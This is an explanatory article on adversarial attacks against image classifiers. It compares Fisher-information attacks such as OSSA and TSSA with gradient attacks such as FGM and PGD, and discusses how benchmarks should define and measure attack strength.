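# Comparing Fisher-information adversarial attacks with gradient-based attacks: how to design benchmarks of attack strength

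## What it means to attack a classifier and to call one attack stronger

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier misclassifies it. In the usual example, an attacker alters an image's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised a cat now labels the picture a dog. Researchers use such attacks mostly to test how a model behaves in the worst case. Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss to choose how to change the input. A smaller family uses the Fisher information matrix of the model's output, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities change when the input moves slightly in each direction.

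*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) presents the Fisher approach as stronger than the gradient-based one. It compares the one-step spectral attack (OSSA), which takes a single step along the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, with the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step along the loss gradient. OSSA fooled image classifiers more often on two of three datasets and needed smaller perturbations on average on all three. Whether this makes OSSA the stronger attack depends on what "stronger" means, and people who test classifiers use the word in at least three senses.

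### The classifier and its loss

An image classifier takes an input $x$, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2.2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. This gives a loss of about 0.11 if the first class is correct and about 2.3 if the second is.

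During training, an optimiser differentiates this loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the input. The resulting input gradient has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a small step of fixed Euclidean length. For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formula that rearranges to

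$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\bigl(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\bigr)$$

The gradient pushes the correct logit down and the others up, each in proportion to its probability. It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the correct class. On a very confident model, the computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to move in, even if a small change to the input would change the model's decision.

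### What the attacker may do

The perturbation $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds to $x$, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. In a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. Neither norm perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016) make this point about every distance measure in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, though they rely on earlier work that found such norms a reasonable approximation. Both norms are exact, which makes results easy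 to compare.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. FGM and OSSA are white-box attacks because they need gradients. However, an attacker can craft a perturbation on one model and try it on another whose weights are unknown. Zhao and colleagues tested OSSA in both the white-box and black-box settings.

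An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Evaluators also use targeted searches to solve the untargeted problem, by aiming at each wrong class in turn and keeping the misclassified input closest to the original. Carlini and Wagner regard the ordinary untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of doing this.

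### Two optimisation problems

Attacks fall into two families according to what they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the perturbation, the budget, and looks for the highest loss it can reach within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $p$ is 2 or ∞, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

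$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c z_c(x+\delta) \neq y,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

A minimum-norm attack gives more information than a fixed-budget attack. If it fools the model with a perturbation of norm 0.4, we know the model fails on that image at every budget from 0.4 upwards. A fixed-budget attack tests one budget at a time, so an evaluator who wants the distance has to rerun it at other budgets to find the smallest that works. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this for every fixed-budget attack they tested in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks. Zhao and colleagues likewise used a binary search over perturbation size to get their average distances.

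Raising the loss also does not always cause an error. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. A perturbation that leaves the probabilities at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.92, but the model still classifies the input correctly. Another that leaves them at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 causes an error with a loss of only 0.80. Cross-entropy is usually a good proxy for the attacker's goal, but some attacks replace it with the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, which is positive exactly when the model errs.

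Fisher attacks begin from yet another stand-in, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $q$ has moved from another, $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a two-class model gives an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and gives the perturbed image 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. (Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.311, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.) The model's decision stays the same, since 0.6 is still the larger number. If an image near the boundary between the classes moves from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the decision flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. KL divergence measures how much the prediction changed, and its formula does not include the correct label. Zhao and colleagues chose it because,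 for small perturbations, it reduces to a quadratic form in the Fisher matrix, whose maximum is easy to find.

### Why a weak attack makes a model look safe

Random testing is poor at exposing rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out. An attack instead searches for inputs that cause failures. The usual summary of a model's robustness is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the budget.

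Checking every perturbation within a budget is generally intractable for a neural network, so evaluators run an attack and count the correctly classified inputs that survive it. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, while an unsuccessful one may have missed an adversarial perturbation. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack turns 300 of those into errors. True robust accuracy is then at most 60%. If a better attack turns 450 into errors, the bound falls to 45%, although the model has not changed. An attack also gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that works. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as $d(x) \ge \|\delta^\star(x)\|_p$, where $d(x)$ is the norm the attack achieves and $\delta^\star(x)$ is the unknown smallest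 perturbation.

Certified methods instead give a lower bound on robust accuracy, by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. But these bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models trained without the certification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore left them out of *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, and relied on attacks alone.

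A high robust accuracy can therefore come from a good defence or a weak attack, and the accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks that each succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

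The overestimate is sometimes smaller. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that on ImageNet, a large image dataset, projected gradient descent (PGD) typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that the RobustBench ensemble gives. PGD is an ordinary gradient attack that repeats small gradient steps and returns to the budget whenever a step leaves it. How much a simpler attack overestimates robustness evidently depends on the models under test.

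The one-sidedness partly helps when comparing attacks. Anyone can check a successful perturbation by running the model on the perturbed image and measuring the perturbation's norm. If OSSA fools a model with a smaller ℓ2 perturbation than FGM needs on the same image, OSSA is the stronger attack on that image, and no later work can change that result. The comparison doesn't show whether either attack came close to the minimum perturbation.

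### Three questions inside "stronger"

**Which attack finds the smaller perturbation on a given model?** Zhao and colleagues claimed an advantage for OSSA in this sense. A higher success rate at a fixed budget also counts, since it means that the attack found perturbations within that budget for more images. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on every model, because each one makes assumptions about the model and may do much worse where those assumptions fail. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), the new attack often found lower robust accuracy than established attacks, but on some models the established attacks beat it by up to five percentage points. A result on a few networks supports a claim about those networks, and extending the claim to others requires testing them.

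**Which attack reaches the same result with less computation?** Computation is counted in passes, each a forward or backward run through the model. Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD with a fixed step size under the ℓ∞ norm often loops through perturbations it has already tried when it cannot fool the model. Their version stops as soon as it detects a repeat, and it gives exactly the same robustness estimate as standard PGD with up to 96% less computation. It doesn't find smaller perturbations, but someone who has to test a large model may care more about the saved computation than about a slightly smaller norm.

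More often, the attack that finds smaller perturbations also takes longer to run. In AttackBench, an automatic variant of PGD (APGD) was slightly better than PDPGD at finding small perturbations on ImageNet under the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, but it took about three times as long. APGD is the stronger attack if time is unlimited, but PDPGD may well be stronger if the limit is an hour on one machine. Running time matters for Fisher attacks because finding an eigenvector takes more work than computing one gradient. Zhao and colleagues timed several ways of computing the eigenvector but gave no matching time for FGM.

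**Which attack adds most to the ones an evaluator already runs?** Careful evaluators do not rely on one attack. They run several and keep, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found, the best-known distance. A new attack improves the evaluation only on images where it beats all the others, and its average performance can be a bad guide to that. Suppose an evaluator already runs attack A and may add either B or C. These are invented distances for four images:

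| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (already in use) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best of A and B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| Best of A and C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Adding C lowers the mean best-known distance by more than five times as much as adding B, even though B beats A on every image and C has the worst average of the three. This is because C succeeds at a small distance on the one image where A does badly.

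Real ensembles follow this logic. Croce and Hein put a black-box attack into AutoAttack beside three gradient-based ones because they wanted methods that fail in different ways, and Carlini and colleagues advise against running several near-copies of one attack. Scionis and colleagues calculated which attacks to include. Starting from an empty ensemble, they repeatedly gave passes to whichever attack would bring the most improvement per extra pass, measured over 17 models. In their largest ensemble for the ℓ1 norm, an attack called FMN received 300 of the 12,000 passes. It would rank low by share of passes, but the procedure included it because at some step it offered the most improvement per extra pass.

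A Fisher attack that is weaker on average than a good gradient attack would still be worth running if it fooled the model on images where gradient attacks fail. A Fisher attack could also beat FGM on every image but add nothing to an ensemble that already contains PGD. Average norms and overall success rates cannot distinguish these cases. The evaluator needs the distance for each image, both for the Fisher attack and for every attack they already have.

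## How Fisher-information attacks choose a perturbation

A Fisher attack is designed to make the KL divergence between the model's clean and perturbed predictions as large as the budget allows. For small perturbations, the Fisher matrix describes how fast that divergence grows in each direction.

### The Fisher matrix

For each class $k$, let $g_k = \nabla_x \log p_k(x)$ be the input gradient of that class's log-probability. The Fisher matrix at $x$ is

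$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, g_k g_k^\top$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the number $g_k^\top \delta$ is approximately the change in $\log p_k$. So $\delta^\top G\, \delta = \sum_k p_k (g_k^\top \delta)^2$ is the average squared change in the log-probabilities, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. Like the KL divergence, it does not depend on the correct label. Statisticians usually define the Fisher matrix with respect to a model's parameters, but here the weights stay fixed and the input takes the parameters' place.

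For a softmax classifier, $g_k$ is the gradient of logit $k$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, so $G$ is the covariance matrix of the logit gradients. If one class has nearly all the probability, this covariance is close to zero. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the largest eigenvalue of $G$ to measure robustness and interpret a small value as a sign of a stable region. That interpretation is safe only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. For example, if a two-class model has a logit gap of 2, multiplying all its logits by ten leaves every decision unchanged but makes the largest eigenvalue about 500,000 times smaller.

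$G$ also has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, because the vectors $g_k$, weighted by $p_k$, sum to zero. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 by 32 colour images, has ten classes and 3,072 pixel values per image. At this level of approximation, at most nine perpendicular directions out of 3,072 affect the prediction.

A toy model makes the later steps easier to follow. It has two input values and three classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. Its logits are linear, with gradients (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). Ignoring limits on the input values, the formula gives

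$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 2.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

### From the divergence to an eigenvector

The divergence between the two predictions is

$$D(\delta) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\bigl[\log p_k(x) - \log p_k(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, work through the approximation line by line. It starts with a second-order Taylor expansion of each log-probability, where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p_k$:

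$$\log p_k(x+\delta) \approx \log p_k(x) + g_k^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_k\,\delta$$

Substituting this into $D(\delta)$ leaves a first-order and a second-order term:

$$D(\delta) \approx -\Bigl(\sum_k p_k g_k\Bigr)^{\!\top}\delta \;-\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Bigl(\sum_k p_k H_k\Bigr)\delta$$

The first term is zero. Since $p_k g_k = \nabla p_k$, the sum is the gradient of $\sum_k p_k$, and the probabilities always add up to 1. For the second term, differentiating $g_k = \nabla p_k / p_k$ once more gives

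$$H_k = \frac{\nabla^2 p_k}{p_k} - g_k g_k^\top$$

Multiplying by $p_k$ and summing over the classes removes the first part for the same reason and leaves $-G$. Therefore

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

To maximise $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ under an ℓ2 budget $\varepsilon$, we can write $\delta$ as a combination of the perpendicular unit eigenvectors of $G$, with coefficients $c_i$. Then $\delta^\top G\,\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$, and the squared coefficients add up to $\varepsilon^2$ when the perturbation uses the whole budget. The sum is largest when $\delta$ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, which gives a divergence of about $\tfrac12\lambda_1\varepsilon^2$. In the toy model, the eigenvalues are 2.68 and 0.72, and the leading eigenvector is (0.25, −0.97).

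The eigenvector (0.25, −0.97) could equally be written as (−0.25, 0.97), because an eigenvector determines a line but not which way to move along it. $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ also has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. The loss, however, has a first-order term, so a small step one way usually raises it and the same step the other way lowers it. In the toy model, the loss gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so a small step along (0.25, −0.97) lowers the loss and makes the model more confident in the correct class. The attacker wants the opposite, and therefore needs the correct label to choose the sign.

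### The one-step spectral attack

Zhao and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, OSSA. Its basic form has four steps:

1. Start from a random vector $\eta$ of length 1.
2. Replace $\eta$ with $G\eta$ and rescale it to length 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until $\eta$ stops changing.
4. Compute the loss at $x+\eta$. If it is no higher than the loss at $x$, replace $\eta$ with $-\eta$.

Steps 2 and 3 are power iteration. Each multiplication by $G$ scales the component of $\eta$ along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component along the leading eigenvector soon dominates. Starting from (1, 0) in the toy model, three rounds give (0.87, −0.50), (0.50, −0.87) and (0.32, −0.95), and the last is already close to the leading eigenvector. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal.

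The attacker never has to write out $G$. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours it would have about 72 billion entries. The product needs only the class gradients:

$$G\eta = \sum_k p_k\,(g_k^\top\eta)\,g_k$$

For each class, the attacker computes the inner product $g_k^\top\eta$, a single number, and uses it to scale $g_k$.

Even this sum is long for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it from about 200 random draws of a class, weighted by predicted probability. They report that the attack works as well as before. However, if the model gives its top class a probability of 0.9999, all 200 draws land on that class about 98% of the time, and the estimate of $G\eta$ then lies along that class's gradient. If the prediction is correct, the loss gradient lies along the same line, so on very confident predictions the sampled attack will mostly do what FGM does.

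The sign check can also keep the wrong sign, because it only tests whether the loss at $x+\eta$ exceeds the clean loss, using a step of length 1 whatever the budget. In the toy model, power iteration from (1, 0) ends at (0.25, −0.97), which has the wrong sign. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6937, because the probability of class 2 rises almost exactly as much as that of class 3 falls. The algorithm keeps the direction because of this small increase, but the model still predicts the correct class. The opposite step raises the loss to 3.02 and gives class 3 a probability of 0.93.

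Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, use a safer rule in their own Fisher attack. They compare the two signs and keep the one that lowers the probability of the original class more. This takes at most one more forward pass. An evaluator who runs OSSA should probably adopt the rule and compare the signs after scaling the perturbation to the budget.

Zhao and colleagues also describe an iterated version, which moves a short distance along the Fisher direction, computes a new matrix at the new point and repeats. They set the step size $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 for MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), 0.025 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0125 for ImageNet. The paper's formula sets the squared norm of the perturbation equal to $\varepsilon$, but its experiments call $\varepsilon$ the perturbation size, so anyone reproducing the attack has to decide which is meant.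 If $\varepsilon$ is the squared norm, 0.05 means a step of length 0.22. After the first step, each new matrix measures change from the current prediction, not the clean one. The iterated attack is greedy, meaning that it takes the largest local change at each step, and these changes need not add up to the largest total change.

### An exact shortcut

Power iteration is unnecessary when the number of classes is small. Wei and colleagues find the leading eigenvector exactly from a matrix with only $K$ rows and columns. Put the class gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of the class probabilities. With $A = Q\Lambda^{1/2}$, the Fisher matrix is $G = AA^\top$. Now reverse the order of the factors:

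$$B = A^\top A, \qquad B_{jk} = \sqrt{p_j p_k}\; g_j^\top g_k$$

If $u$ is an eigenvector of $B$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$G\,(Au) = A\,(A^\top A\,u) = A\,(\lambda u) = \lambda\,(Au)$$

so $Au$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with the same eigenvalue. For CIFAR-10 the attacker computes ten gradients, takes their inner products, solves a 10 by 10 eigenvalue problem and multiplies the result by $A$. The only remaining work is to rescale the vector to the budget and choose its sign. Zhang and colleagues use the same small matrix when they need only the eigenvalue.

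The shortcut needs no random start and no rule for when to stop iterating, so benchmark designers can use it as a reference to check an implementation of OSSA. It still needs the gradient of every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes.

Wei and colleagues use the eigenvector to generate training examples, and their algorithm differs from OSSA in two ways. First, it replaces each entry of the eigenvector with its sign and multiplies by $\varepsilon$, which gives an ℓ∞ perturbation. The eigenvector solves the ℓ2 problem, but taking its signs does not in general solve the ℓ∞ problem. Second, the algorithm does not check the overall sign of the eigenvector, so whether an example raises or lowers the loss depends on whether the eigenvalue routine returns the vector or its negative. This may do little harm in training, but an attack meant to measure robustness needs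 to choose the sign that raises the loss.

### The two-step spectral attack

OSSA uses the Fisher matrix at the clean input only. As the input moves, the probabilities change and the matrix changes with them. In a real network the logit gradients change as well. The toy model has linear logits, and the approximation still fails once the step is long enough:

| Step length | $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$ | True divergence, loss-raising sign | True divergence, opposite sign |
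|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0134 | 0.0145 | 0.0124 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 0.62 |

Tron and colleagues approach this through geometry. They measure the length of a very short step $\delta$ at a point $x$ as $\sqrt{\delta^\top G(x)\,\delta}$, so a step counts as long if it changes the prediction a lot. A geodesic is a path that is as short as possible, at least locally, under this measure. Their ideal attack follows a geodesic and makes it as long as it can while the end point stays within the ordinary ℓ2 budget:

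$$\max_v\; v^\top G(x)\,v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\exp_x(v) - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\exp_x(v)$ is the end point of the geodesic that leaves $x$ with initial velocity $v$. Computing it requires solving a differential equation for every candidate $v$, which is too slow. Replacing $\exp_x(v)$ with a single straight step, $x+v$, gives the problem that OSSA solves. TSSA uses two straight steps instead.

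The first step $v$ follows the Fisher direction for a length $\mu < \varepsilon$, using only part of the budget. The second step $w$ maximises $w^\top G(x+v)\,w$ subject to $\|v+w\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. Because this constraint complicates the problem, Tron and colleagues also give a simpler version that limits $\|w\|_2$ to $\varepsilon-\mu$. The second step is then the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix at $x+v$, scaled to the remaining length. Its sign must again be chosen. The total perturbation can't exceed the budget, and it falls slightly short if the two steps point in different directions.

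With a budget of 1 and a first step of 0.6, the Fisher direction in the toy model turns by about 5 degrees before the second step. The final loss is 3.05, compared with 3.02 for OSSA, and the divergence hardly changes. A network whose Fisher direction turns more sharply should benefit more from the second step.

Tron and colleagues attribute the benefit to curvature, and they derive a second way of computing $w$ that shows where curvature comes in. They choose coordinates around $x$ in which the Fisher matrix is the identity on the directions that affect the prediction. In those coordinates, to second order, the matrix at $x+v$ is

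$$I + \tfrac13 R_v$$

where $R_v$ combines the first step with the Riemann curvature tensor, the standard description of how a space bends. If the tensor is zero, the correction vanishes. An explicit formula for the tensor of a neural network is impractical, however, and in their toy experiments Tron and colleagues simply recompute the Fisher matrix at $x+v$.

Recomputing the Fisher direction captures more than the curvature tensor does. The paper's toy problem has two classes, so the Fisher matrix has rank one and the paths that matter are curves. A curve has no intrinsic Riemannian curvature, so the tensor would contribute nothing. For this problem, the paper plots how fast the Fisher direction turns in the input space. This turning is a good reason to take a second step, but a two-step gradient attack also recomputes its direction halfway. Any advantage of TSSA over OSSA could therefore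 come from evaluating the model at two points, and a test that compares only these two attacks cannot show whether it does.

For the toy problem, Tron and colleagues rescale the second step, $w$, so that its length and that of the first step, $v$, satisfy $\|v\|_2^2 + \|w\|_2^2 = \varepsilon^2$. This keeps the total length at $\varepsilon$ only if the two steps are perpendicular. If they are nearly parallel, as they are when the direction turns slowly, a first step of $0.6\varepsilon$ leads to a second of $0.8\varepsilon$ and a total of almost $1.4\varepsilon$. In their experiments, the first step gets 60% of the budget, but they do not say which rule sets the length of the second. Evaluators should therefore measure the norm of $v+w$ before comparing TSSA with other attacks.

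According to Tron and colleagues, a straight step is accurate enough for small budgets, and the correction helps for intermediate ones. For large budgets, two steps no longer follow the geodesic, even when implemented correctly. The published version, *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (Tron, Couëllan and Puechmorel, 2024), keeps the two-step path and adds a comparison with AutoAttack.

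### What the optimality theorem proves

Zhao and colleagues support OSSA with a theorem that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently small perturbation from their algorithm is "optimal". They call a perturbation optimal if the network does not "compress" it, meaning that the network preserves its length as measured by the Fisher matrix on the input side and by the corresponding Fisher matrix of the output probabilities on the output side. The term is easy to misread as meaning that no smaller perturbation fools the model.

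The leading eigenvector has a nonzero eigenvalue, so it has no component in the directions that leave the prediction unchanged. The network preserves length in the remaining directions, so the eigenvector is optimal.

This argument applies to far more than the leading eigenvector. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the input, and $G_z$ the Fisher matrix of those probabilities. Then $G = J^\top G_z J$, and for every perturbation $\eta$

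$$\eta^\top G\,\eta = (J\eta)^\top G_z\,(J\eta)$$

The two lengths agree because the input-side measure is defined from the output-side one. The second and third eigenvectors pass the same test if their eigenvalues are nonzero. The loss gradient also passes, because it equals $-g_y$ for the correct class $y$ and has no component in the directions that leave the prediction unchanged. FGM's ℓ2 perturbation is also optimal by this definition, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer OSSA.

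Another technical problem is that the theorem assumes $JJ^\top$ is invertible. It never is when the outputs are all $K$ softmax probabilities, because they sum to 1 and so the rows of $J$ sum to zero. Dropping one redundant probability fixes this, but the conclusion is still weak.

OSSA has an optimality property, but it comes from the eigenvalue argument, not from this theorem. Among small perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the leading eigenvector produces the largest divergence, to second order. It need not be the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. For example, suppose another linear model has two inputs, class probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and logit gradients of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 6). The third class is unlikely but very sensitive to the second input, so the Fisher direction, (−0.09, 1.00), lies almost entirely along that input. A step in this direction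 must reach length 0.385 to change the prediction, whereas increasing the first input by only 0.105 changes it to the second class.

Tron and colleagues maximise change within a budget and say that nothing guarantees a change of class. Wei and colleagues call a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" if it raises the loss without changing the predicted class, and they propose the Fisher direction as a remedy. But a perturbation can also produce a large divergence without changing the class.

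### Natural gradients in a black-box attack

*Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Pu Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by a different team from OSSA's, uses Fisher information for another purpose. Its black-box attack needs only the model's output probabilities. Because each query may cost money or attract attention, the attack is designed to fool the model with as few queries as possible within a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

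The ZO-NGD attack minimises a loss $f$, the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class, set to zero once the model misclassifies the input. To estimate the gradient of $f$, the attacker queries the model at the current point and at $R$ points displaced from it in random directions. The attacker divides each change in $f$ by the size of the displacement, multiplies the result by the corresponding direction, and averages the resulting vectors. The main experiments use 40 directions, so each step takes 41 queries. The same model outputs also give an estimate of $s$, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability, so the Fisher information requires no extra queries.

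A full Fisher matrix would need the gradient of every class. Pu Zhao and colleagues keep only the correct class and add a small constant $\gamma$ to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse:

$$\hat F = s s^\top + \gamma I$$

They then replace the ordinary gradient step with a natural-gradient step, which multiplies the estimated gradient of $f$ by $\hat F^{-1}$. The formula for the inverse simplifies to

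$$\hat F^{-1} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(I - \frac{s s^\top}{\gamma + \|s\|_2^2}\right)$$

so the attacker needs only inner products and sums of image-sized vectors. After each step a projection brings the perturbation back within the budget.

The inverse reverses the role that Fisher information has in OSSA. Suppose $s$ has length 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the value used in the ZO-NGD experiments. The part of the gradient along $s$ is then multiplied by 0.99, and the part perpendicular to $s$ by 100. OSSA would put the whole perturbation along $s$, because it is the leading eigenvector of $\hat F$, while ZO-NGD reduces movement in that direction relative to all the others.

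OSSA maximizes divergence per unit of change in the input, whereas a natural-gradient step maximizes the fall in the loss per unit of divergence. The latter can help an iterative method choose sensible steps when the loss is much steeper in some places than in others. With two classes and exact gradients, the gradient of $f$ is parallel to $s$, so multiplying by $\hat F^{-1}$ changes only the length of the step, not its direction. A saving in queries can therefore come entirely from better step lengths, so it is not evidence that the leading eigenvector of the full Fisher matrix is a better direction than the loss gradient.

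## When the Fisher direction differs from the gradient

With two classes, the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix lies along the same line as the loss gradient, so it cannot be a better direction. Under an ℓ2 budget, OSSA and FGM can differ only when the model has at least three classes. The model then determines which attack needs the smaller perturbation.

### Two classes

Let $f = z_1 - z_2$ be the difference between the two logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. The input gradients of the two log-probabilities are $g_1 = (1-p)\nabla f$ and $g_2 = -p\,\nabla f$. Putting them into the definition of the Fisher matrix gives

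$$G = p(1-p)^2\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + (1-p)\,p^2\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top = p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$$

This matrix maps every vector to a multiple of $\nabla f$, so $\nabla f$ is its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, up to scaling. If the first class is correct, the loss gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla f$, which lies along the same line. OSSA and ℓ2 FGM therefore produce the same perturbation once their vectors are scaled to the budget and given the sign that raises the loss.

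Tron and colleagues derive the same matrix for a network with a single output probability, writing it as $\nabla p\,\nabla p^\top / (p(1-p))$. Substituting $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla f$ gives the formula above. So in their two-class XOR experiment, OSSA is identical to FGM, and TSSA takes two gradient steps of preset lengths.

This gives benchmark designers an easy test of their code. On a two-class model, OSSA and ℓ2 FGM should agree to within rounding error, and power iteration should converge after one multiplication. If they disagree, the most likely cause is a wrong sign.

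The identity is also useful for finding errors in formulas. Zhang and colleagues bound the largest eigenvalue of $G$ by $\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J_z\|_2^2$, where $J_z$ is the matrix of logit gradients and $\|J_z\|_2$ is its largest singular value. Suppose the two logit gradients are $v$ and $-v$. Then $\nabla f = 2v$, so the largest eigenvalue is $4p(1-p)\|v\|^2$, but the bound is only $2p(1-p)\|v\|^2$ and needs an extra factor of 2.

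### An average and a principal axis

For any number of classes, $G$ is the covariance matrix of the logit gradients, with class $k$ weighted by $p_k$:

$$G = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \mu)(\nabla z_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_j\,\nabla z_j$$

To compare $G$ with the loss gradient, let $a_j = \nabla z_j - \nabla z_y$ for each wrong class $j$, which we can call a rival of the correct class $y$. A small step along $a_j$ is the fastest way for the rival's logit to gain on the correct one. The loss gradient is $\nabla L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j a_j$. A covariance does not change if we subtract the same vector from every item, so we can subtract $\nabla z_y$ from every logit gradient. The correct class then contributes a zero vector, each rival contributes $a_j$, and the mean is exactly $\nabla L$. This gives

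$$G = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,a_j a_j^\top - \nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$$

Suppose the model is confident and correct, the rivals share a total probability of $s = 0.01$, and let $w_j = p_j/s$ be each rival's share. The first term of $G$ is then $s\sum_j w_j a_j a_j^\top$, and the second is usually negligible because it scales with $s^2$. The loss gradient points along $\sum_j w_j a_j$, a weighted average of the directions towards the rivals. The Fisher direction is the principal axis of those directions, which is the line through the origin that maximizes the weighted sum of their squared projections.

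The gradient averages the rivals' vectors $a_j$, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. They do not cancel in $G$, which is a sum of squares. Squaring also gives long vectors more influence, since doubling the length of $a_j$ doubles its contribution to the gradient but quadruples its contribution to $G$.

There is a close connection between the two objectives as well. If the logits are linear in the input, the KL divergence that OSSA tries to maximise satisfies

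$$D(\delta) = L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \nabla L^\top\delta$$

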